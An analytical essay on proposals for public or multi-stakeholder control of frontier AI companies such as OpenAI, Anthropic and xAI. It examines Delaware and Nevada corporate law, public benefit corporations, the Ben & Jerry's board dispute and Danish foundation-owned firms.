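# Public and multi-stakeholder control of frontier AI developers: the proposals and the legal obstacles

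## What control of an AI company consists of, and the law that allocates it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Legal control of such a company is the power to choose its directors, or to direct or block its major decisions. Founders now hold much of that power, though OpenAI and Anthropic have given part or all of it to other bodies. Many people have proposed going further and giving it to a charity, a trust, a government or a group of governments.

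The case for outside control begins with the profit motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, applies to AI companies an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They point out that regulation cannot make a company pay for every harm it causes, and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. So it matters whether companies behave well voluntarily, and Hart and Zingales think that public companies tend to stop doing so. If a bidder offers a high price for a company in order to run it more ruthlessly, each small shareholder knows that their own few shares will not decide the outcome, and sells. Directors who see this coming choose the ruthless course first and keep their seats. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. In AI, the harms at issue range from biased decisions and lost privacy to terrorism and, in some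 people's view, human extinction. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, makes a separate argument about legitimacy. AI companies ask societies to trust them with systems that may shape courts, schools and national security, and Kalash argues that the companies' own assurances are no longer enough.

The main objection to outside control is that it makes a company slower and more political. A body that must approve a decision needs time to understand it, and rivals with no such body will not wait. Kalash, who favors small public stakes, fears that deeper state involvement would politicize models, protect favored firms and turn AI into a surveillance tool. A government that owns part of a developer may also hesitate to investigate it, since it would be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. These political worries apply much less to a charity or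 a private trust, although one can still ask who chose those bodies.

### Five powers

"Public control" of an AI company can mean any of five powers, and it is possible to hold one without the others.

The most familiar form of control is the power to elect directors. Directors run the company and appoint its chief executive, so whoever elects them has a great deal of indirect influence. Directors owe an enforceable duty of care and loyalty (a fiduciary duty) to the company and its stockholders as a whole, so the person or body that elects them cannot simply tell them how to vote, but can choose people with a certain outlook and replace them if they disappoint.

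A veto is a narrower and more direct form of control. Its holder can block decisions on an agreed list, such as a merger or a change of the company's purpose, but cannot initiate them. If the list covers the sale of a developer but not the release of its models, the holder cannot use the veto to stop the release of a model it thinks is dangerous. Governments sometimes hold vetoes through a golden share, which carries a veto or an appointment right out of proportion to its economic value.

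Owning shares in a company often doesn't give the holder control. Shares carry a claim on the company's profits, but they carry votes only if its founding document attaches votes to that kind of share. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, all of it in non-voting stock. Kalash wants governments to hold AI shares on similar terms, in a separate fund with its votes capped or suspended. The public would then receive income from the company while the same people continued to run it.

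A government can issue binding orders to a company under a statute outside company law. These orders can require the company to do something or to stop, but the owners keep their shares and their directors. The government can order only what the statute authorizes, and the company can contest the order in court.

The fifth power is owning the assets outright. When a government takes ownership, this is called nationalization, and in the United States the Constitution requires just compensation for the property taken. In theory this is the most complete of the five powers, but an AI developer's assets are unusual. A new owner could copy the trained model, which is a very large file of numbers, but the researchers can resign, and the computers that train and run the model often belong to other firms. Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly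 all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the strongest pressure on AI companies' missions comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits. Its example is OpenAI in November 2023, when employees and Microsoft forced the return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, after the nonprofit board had dismissed him. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. An outside body that wants to direct a developer seems to need legal control, but this episode is fairly good evidence that legal control may not be enough.

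### Control and regulation

Regulation sets rules for every company that does a certain thing and leaves each company's owners in charge of everything the rules do not cover. For instance, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for harm even without fault. A developer that sells in Europe must bear that liability, but it still decides what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to.

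Unlike a general law, control applies to one company and extends to decisions there that no legislator foresaw. Most of its appeal is that a director can act on what the engineers found last week, while a legislature has to anticipate a danger and describe it in general terms. But a controlling body need not treat competitors alike, and it can often act without giving public reasons. Kalash concludes that rules on content, safety and liability belong in general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts, and that governments should not pursue them through shareholder pressure.

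Control and regulation are poor substitutes for each other. Control of one developer leaves its rivals free to do whatever it has given up. The distinction between control and regulation is less clear when a government sends an order to a single named company. An order that commands or blocks a major decision is an exercise of control, even if a regulator signs it.

### The Delaware rules

American courts generally settle disputes about a company's internal power by the law of the state where the company is incorporated. For OpenAI and Anthropic that state is Delaware. (Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance investors' returns against the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit.)

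Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* provides that the business of every corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", not by stockholders or anyone else, unless the statute or the corporation's charter makes an exception. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the board. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this reluctance, known as the business judgment rule, as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, its share classes and their voting rights, and it may give some of the board's powers to another person.

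Section 151 lets the charter create share classes, groups of shares with their own voting and economic rights. A class may have many votes per share, one, or none. The effect is easy to calculate. If founders own a fraction *f* of all shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes while every other share carries one, their part of the total vote is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own 10% of the company have about 53% of the votes. They keep their majority until their holding falls to one-eleventh of the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a class of shares with ten votes each. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 52% of the votes.

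A charter can also allocate control of the board without regard to how many shares each investor owns. Under section 141(d), it may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and may give some directors more votes than others at board meetings. The holder of a single share with no claim on profits can therefore elect most of a board. If a class elected a director, section 141(k) lets only the holders of that class remove the director without cause. Other investors would have to show cause, however many shares they own.

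Under Section 242, those investors can amend the charter only if the board proposes the amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it. If the amendment would change the powers or special rights of one class for the worse, that class must also approve it separately. A trust or government that holds the only share of its class can therefore block any amendment that would weaken its rights. A merger can avoid the class vote by exchanging the special share for something else, so careful drafters extend the vote to mergers.

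A company can also grant a veto by contract, and the law on such contracts has changed recently. Kenneth Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. He kept 96.8% of the votes through a second share class, and the company signed an agreement that required its board to get his approval for major decisions. A Florida firefighters' pension fund bought shares that November and sued in March 2023 (InvestmentNews, *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control*, 2026). In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the fund. Such agreements were common, but section 141(a) puts the board in charge unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and neither authorized this agreement.

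The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code. A company may now promise by contract to a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of named persons or bodies. The contract may not contradict the charter or include any term that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. A company that breaks its promise faces ordinary contract remedies.

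In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the fund had sued too late. The fund might have escaped the time limit if the vetoes had been void from the start, but they were only voidable, because a charter amendment could lawfully have granted the same ones, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid or address the substance of the new section. A veto is probably still more durable in the charter than in a contract. The parties to a contract can normally agree to change it, whereas a charter amendment must be publicly filed and needs the votes that section 242 requires.

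### Who owns and votes the developers now

OpenAI separated ownership from control when it reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the shares and Microsoft has 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). These percentages are probably somewhat out of date, because in March 2026 OpenAI agreed to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If all of that money arrives, the new investors will hold about 14% and the foundation's stake will shrink to roughly 22%, not counting any shares it sells or its rights to more. Its right to appoint directors does not shrink with its stake. Altman held no shares as of February 2026, according to The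 Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but they cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters through one special share. A trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. The filing warns buyers of the ordinary stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

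The other three developers are part of larger companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in 2026 (Reuters, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*). Musk had roughly 85% of SpaceX's votes before its listing that June, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware rules do not apply to it.

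| Developer | Main owners | Who chooses the directors | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% | OpenAI Foundation | October 2025, before the 2026 funding round |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7% and Google 13.7%, both without votes; founders about 10% | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share outvotes all others on the rest | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet, where Page and Brin have over half of the votes | June 2026 |
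| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX, where Musk had about 85% of the votes | Shortly before the June 2026 listing |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta | Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has over half of the votes | 2025 |

### Developers inside larger companies

An outside body would have trouble gaining control of a unit inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind or Meta's AI unit. A department has no charter, shares or board of its own. A subsidiary has all three, but section 123 of the Delaware Code confirms that a corporation may vote shares it owns, so a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can replace its directors whenever it likes. An independent board at a subsidiary therefore lasts only as long as the parent allows, unless the parent has bound itself by charter or contract.

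The outside body could seek control through the parent company, Alphabet, but this would be very expensive and achieve little. Alphabet's market value was $3.49 trillion on November 16, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, so a 5% stake would have cost about $175 billion. Most of that money would have paid for a share of search, advertising and the rest of Google's business, and Page and Brin could still have outvoted the buyer.

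The parent could instead turn the unit into a separate company with its own charter. That would require the agreement of the parent's board and, in practice, of the founder or founders who can replace that board. The new company would also need money and computers. According to Reuters, SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment in 2025, while the Starlink satellite business, which helped pay for it, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion. A separate xAI would have to raise such sums elsewhere or continue to depend on SpaceX. If it continued to depend on SpaceX, SpaceX would keep much of its influence regardless of the charter.

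Government orders avoid most of these difficulties. A statute can apply to whoever trains a model above a certain size, so it matters little whether the developer is a company or a department within a company.

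## The public benefit corporation, and xAI's decision to give it up

The public benefit corporation is the mildest arrangement that AI developers have tried. It changes what directors may consider but not how they are chosen. OpenAI and Anthropic use Delaware's version. xAI adopted a similar form in Nevada in 2023 and had given it up by May 2024.

### What an ordinary corporation's directors may not do

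The public benefit corporation exists because of a limit on ordinary companies, which a dispute over the classified ads site craigslist made unusually clear. Craigslist was a for-profit company, but it let people post nearly all their ads for free and had only about 34 employees. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned about 72% of the shares. The auction company eBay bought the rest in 2004 and launched a competing site in June 2007.

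On January 1, 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, responded with three measures. They adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which restricted eBay's purchases of more shares and made its existing shares harder to sell. They staggered board elections so eBay could no longer elect a director by itself. They also offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy their stock. eBay declined, and its holding fell from 28.4% to 24.9%.

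In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the rights plan and the share offer but upheld the staggered board. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the rights plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler answered that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010) quotes his statement that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a rights plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

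This still leaves ordinary directors some freedom. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He also wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that higher wages or charitable gifts will eventually benefit stockholders. So the directors of an ordinary AI company could delay a model for safety testing if they thought an accident would ruin the business. Their legal position would be weaker if they admitted choosing the delay despite expecting it to cost stockholders money overall.

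### The balance in Delaware law

Delaware adopted the public benefit corporation in 2013, three years after Maryland, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a good effect, or a reduction of bad effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not weight or rank these interests.

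Section 365 also protects directors who strike the balance. They meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter makes it so. This affects directors' liability because a Delaware charter can free them from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

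The statute protects a board that postpones a model after seeing worrying test results, and it very probably also protects a board that weighs the same results and releases the model.

Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about how well the company has met the objectives, and an assessment of its success. The board therefore chooses both the objectives and the standards. The charter may require the company to publish the statement or to use an outside standard, but the statute requires neither.

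### Who can enforce the balance, and who can end it

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

For AI developers, the two thresholds are far apart. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so a $2 million stake was about a millionth of the company. The listing therefore allowed thousands more investors to bring this kind of lawsuit.

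The listing did not help anyone without stock. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit, so those people have no standing (the right to bring the claim). Someone injured by a model may have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for giving safety too little weight. The subchapter also does not assign a regulator to check how directors balance the competing interests.

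Nobody seems to have enforced the balancing duty in section 365 so far. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that legal scholars could not find a single case in which anyone had enforced a company's stated benefit. Variant counts four listed Delaware public benefit corporations that have faced stockholder suits, none of them about the balancing duty. It also describes Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI as the one attempt to enforce a mission. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the mission was binding. Because Musk sued before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, even a ruling in his favor might have revealed little about section 365.

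Vague purposes are part of the reason. The software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its six stated benefits. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach of either. Variant suggests that an AI developer instead commit to something a court can check, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

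A public benefit corporation can drop even a precisely stated purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, as it stood in 2017, required special votes for certain amendments and mergers, but the legislature removed those requirements in 2020. Now the board can propose deleting the public benefit from the charter, and a simple majority of the voting stock can approve the change unless the charter requires more. According to Variant, a 2024 study by Jens Dammann examined all nineteen public benefit corporations then trading on US markets and found that only four required a higher vote to weaken the mission. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a higher vote to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

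A requirement for a higher vote also has to cover every way a company could give up its public benefit status. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a two-thirds requirement in its charter when it wanted to move its incorporation to Nevada. In 2024 the Court of Chancery let it move on a simple majority vote because the clause did not mention such moves.

### xAI under Nevada law

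X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that it was a benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Those words come from the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, which makes that benefit a purpose of every such company, so the phrase added nothing to what Nevada already required of xAI.

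Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in several respects.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | A general benefit to society and the environment; specific benefits are optional |
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider seven listed factors, with no order of priority unless the company has declared one |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders every year, and on the company's website |
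| Who may sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in a listed company | The company, a director, holders of 2% of a class, owners of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's articles or bylaws authorize |
| Vote to end the status | A majority of the voting stock, after the board proposes it | Two-thirds of every class, including classes that normally have no vote |

The Nevada report must include the board's opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its benefits, and if so how. The company has to apply a standard that an independent body developed, but it can assess itself against that standard without an audit. The Decoder overstated the rule when it reported that an outsider would assess xAI's compliance each year. As in Delaware, directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is supposed to help. The company pays no damages if it fails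 to create the benefit.

According to Variant, xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status by May 2024 and never published a report. Nevada requires the report within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or whenever the company sends shareholders another annual report. If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first report was probably due around the end of April 2024, about when it dropped the status.

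The public learned of the change about fifteen months later, on August 25, 2025, when CNBC and the watchdog group LASST each published an account of it. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists both among its sources. A Nevada company must amend its articles of incorporation to end its benefit corporation status, but the state's benefit corporation rules do not require it to announce the change. For much of those fifteen months, Musk was suing OpenAI over its mission.

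Variant describes the vote to give up benefit corporation status as the same one that elects the board. Nevada law is much stricter and requires the approval of the holders of two-thirds of each class of shares. If xAI followed the law, those shareholders agreed, which I think makes the episode more telling than a decision by Musk alone. A high threshold protects a mission only if some voters want to keep it, and in Nevada, as in Delaware, only shareholders vote.

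xAI then acquired X (formerly Twitter) on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing describes all three companies as under common control. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the second deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Had xAI still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended that status would have needed another two-thirds vote of every class.

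In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). SpaceX listed on June 12 and raised $75 billion (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). By July the xAI business had been renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and Musk controls the class of shares, with ten votes each, that elects a majority of its directors.

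### How much control the form gives

A public benefit corporation gives the public none of the five powers that make up control. Stockholders still elect the directors, and no outsider can veto a decision, give an order or take over the assets. Because no outsider has to approve the company's decisions, they need take no longer than at an ordinary company. Enforcement would be much slower. In the craigslist case, 32 months passed between the directors' measures and the judgment, more than twice as long as xAI kept its benefit status.

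Defenders of the form can reply that its purpose is to free directors, and that this freedom is valuable in itself. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales blame amoral drift both on takeover bids and on directors' belief that they have a duty to maximize stockholder value. That belief can push a company toward profit even without a takeover bid. A public benefit corporation removes the legal basis for it. Directors who want to hold back a dangerous model can accept the cost openly, and investors who object are unlikely to win in court.

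This argument holds for directors who already care about safety, but not for those who don't, because the same statute protects them too. Both the protection and the duty are untested, since no court has yet decided a stockholder suit based on how directors balanced stockholders' interests against the public benefit.

The form is even weaker against pressure from superstakeholders outside the boardroom. Inflection, another AI developer organized as a public benefit corporation, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, according to Variant. Its legal promise to improve "human well-being and productivity" did not bind the people who left.

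OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers that are still public benefit corporations, have both added to the form. *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, describes a review after which OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board. Variant, a fund that invests in such companies, favors additions of this kind but warns that each can make it harder to raise money.

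In Nevada, a company's articles may authorize any person to sue over its public benefit, so xAI could have named a safety charity or a public agency that owned no shares. Delaware's 2% rule has no exception for plaintiffs named in the articles. A Nevada court could not award damages for a failure to create the benefit, but it could make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs. The shareholders could later amend the articles to remove the right to sue, unless the articles made that difficult.

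## Ben and Jerry's, DeepMind and the Danish foundations: earlier attempts to put a mission above investors

Investors elect the board of a public benefit corporation, so its mission lasts only as long as they want it to. A few companies have given some or all control to people whom investors cannot replace. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did this in 2000, and the resulting public fight is still in court. In Denmark, nonprofit foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century with much less trouble. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for an independent structure and did not get it.

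### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) sets out the terms of the unusual division of power that Unilever accepted to get the deal.

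Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An eleven-seat board took charge of the social mission, the charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand. Unilever filled two seats. The nine independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of them. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably thought would harm the brand's integrity.

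For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. In 2008, for instance, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by the board's account, Unilever gave way.

The public fight was about Avi Zinger, whose company had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. Zinger also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. But Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The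 chief executive also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned that promise.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territory beyond its 1967 borders, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board sued Unilever that July, after the transfer had closed. In a December settlement, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying Palestinian almonds or helping the farmers directly. An arbitrator found that Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing Mittal's first choice of groups. In November 2024 the board sued again, over the payments and over statements about Israel that it said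 Unilever had blocked.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum added a retroactive nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws, which ended the terms of Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In all, six of the eight directors left, and the two who stayed had links to the parent company (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). Only the independent directors were supposed to be able to remove one another, and they are challenging the change in court.

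They have had little success so far. On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the case. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), he ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funds, could sue on the company's behalf. The disputes over payments and the board's governance continue, mainly against Magnum. The directors took a year to move from their first resolution to the announcement. More than four years after their first lawsuit, they still do not know whether a court will enforce their powers. Such a board should probably have an explicit right to sue.

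### What the dispute cost

Some of Unilever's losses clearly came from the dispute. More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total sold at almost $1 billion. Unilever was worth about $150 billion at the time, so the sales were less than 1% of that, and selling a share does not take money out of the company that issued it. The direct costs to Unilever were settlement payments of at least $25 million over ten years and legal fees. The dispute also took up management's time.

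The larger figures are much weaker evidence. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's stock lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period around the announcement. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That period includes Unilever's failed bid for the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business, which investors disliked. A fair estimate would compare Unilever's stock with its competitors' in the three days between the announcement and the results, but neither source makes that comparison.

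The same problem applies to two other events that people link to the dispute. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after the GSK bid had failed and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board. The separation covered the whole ice cream business, in which Magnum outsells Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have separated the business partly to escape the independent directors, which is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

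### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will gradually overcome their resistance. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them for a bad decision, and a company cannot easily write a pay contract that rewards success at something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians can therefore make a serious mistake without personal consequences, and it may hurt the mission as well as the investors.

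Fried and Reiter think the directors' intervention at Ben & Jerry's backfired. The directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but Zinger, whose license could have lapsed, ended up with permanent rights. Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, apparently partly over safety, which led to most of the directors losing their seats. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians for their mission again unless investors can remove them, as a large enough majority can at Anthropic. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI developers would help society much, since rivals would do whatever the guardians refused to do.

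This is a real danger, but there are too few cases to show how common it is. Fried and Reiter count only three companies with such guardians, and only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove. Even if both count as failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 16% to 100%.

The record is also biased toward public fights, because lawsuits produce filings that scholars can read, while private compromises often leave no record. Fried and Reiter know about the Waterbury plant from the board's 2022 complaint. The directors may have had other quiet successes during those two decades. They may equally have given in quietly at times, which would support the older criticism that guardians do too little.

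"The opposite of their mission" also seems a little strong as a description of what the directors achieved. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream under license. Some investors may even value the guardians. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), a group of Magnum shareholders fears that the conflict is hurting the brand, so it has asked how the company will preserve the board's independence.

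The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

The case may be a better argument against divided power than against guardians in general. The directors had a veto over the brand, but Unilever chose the chief executive, held the money and completed the transfer to Zinger before the board got to court. Guardians who also chose the chief executive would have had a better chance of getting what they wanted, but they could also have done Unilever far more harm.

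### Companies that foundations own

Much more evidence about self-appointed boards comes from Denmark's industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that control businesses and usually aim above all to preserve them. A founder typically creates one by donating shares, and cannot take them back. The foundation has no owners, and its board usually chooses its own members. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations, which cannot be wound up while their purpose remains valid, except in bankruptcy. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for 146 years, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimated that foundation-controlled companies make up 5% to 10% of the Danish economy but account for most of the country's stock market value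 and corporate research spending.

Two studies by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors found that foundation-owned companies do well. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, since nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when profits rise.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% | Thomsen and colleagues |
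| Gone by age 60, among companies alive at 30 | 30% | 80% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Average return on assets | 12.1% | 10.0% | Schröder and Thomsen |
| Average Tobin's q (market value of stock plus debt, divided by total assets) | 1.63 | 1.32 | Schröder and Thomsen |

The survival figures come from *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of reaching each age and includes companies still operating when the data end. It also found that managers generally left foundation-owned companies less often. After a year of losses, though, their departures rose more than at family-owned companies, so foundations do not seem especially slow to act when a business is in trouble.

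*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared the profitability of 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. In 97 of them, a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The study matched these with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. After it adjusted for debt, age, growth and other differences, the foundation-owned companies' return on assets was still 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher.

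Both results have a serious selection problem. Founders often set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that fail before then never enter the foundation-owned group. The comparison from age 30 onward removes this bias, but founders may still choose foundations for companies that were already unusually solid. The survival study also counts takeovers as deaths. Foundations rarely sell, so part of their survival advantage comes from refusing buyers, which doesn't necessarily mean their businesses are healthier.

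To address selection, Schröder and Thomsen argue that founders could not have predicted profits over the 44 years that the average foundation had held its stake. They also find stronger results where the transfer happened more than 45 years ago, although an initial advantage should have faded by then. This second test is weaker because foundations whose companies collapsed decades ago are missing from the data. Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation ownership causes better performance. Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation, funded the research, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation supported Thomsen. However, *Foundation ownership and firm growth* finds that sales tend to grow more slowly after families transfer companies to foundations.

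The studies are still good evidence that a self-appointed board with no personal stake in profits can oversee a successful business, but poor evidence of how such a board would act if it had to sacrifice profit. Fried and Reiter set Novo Nordisk aside for this reason. Its foundation exists to keep the company stable and to fund research and charity, and it needs the company's dividends to provide that funding. A foundation that had to stop a profitable but dangerous AI model would face a conflict between its mission and profit that Novo Nordisk's foundation rarely faces.

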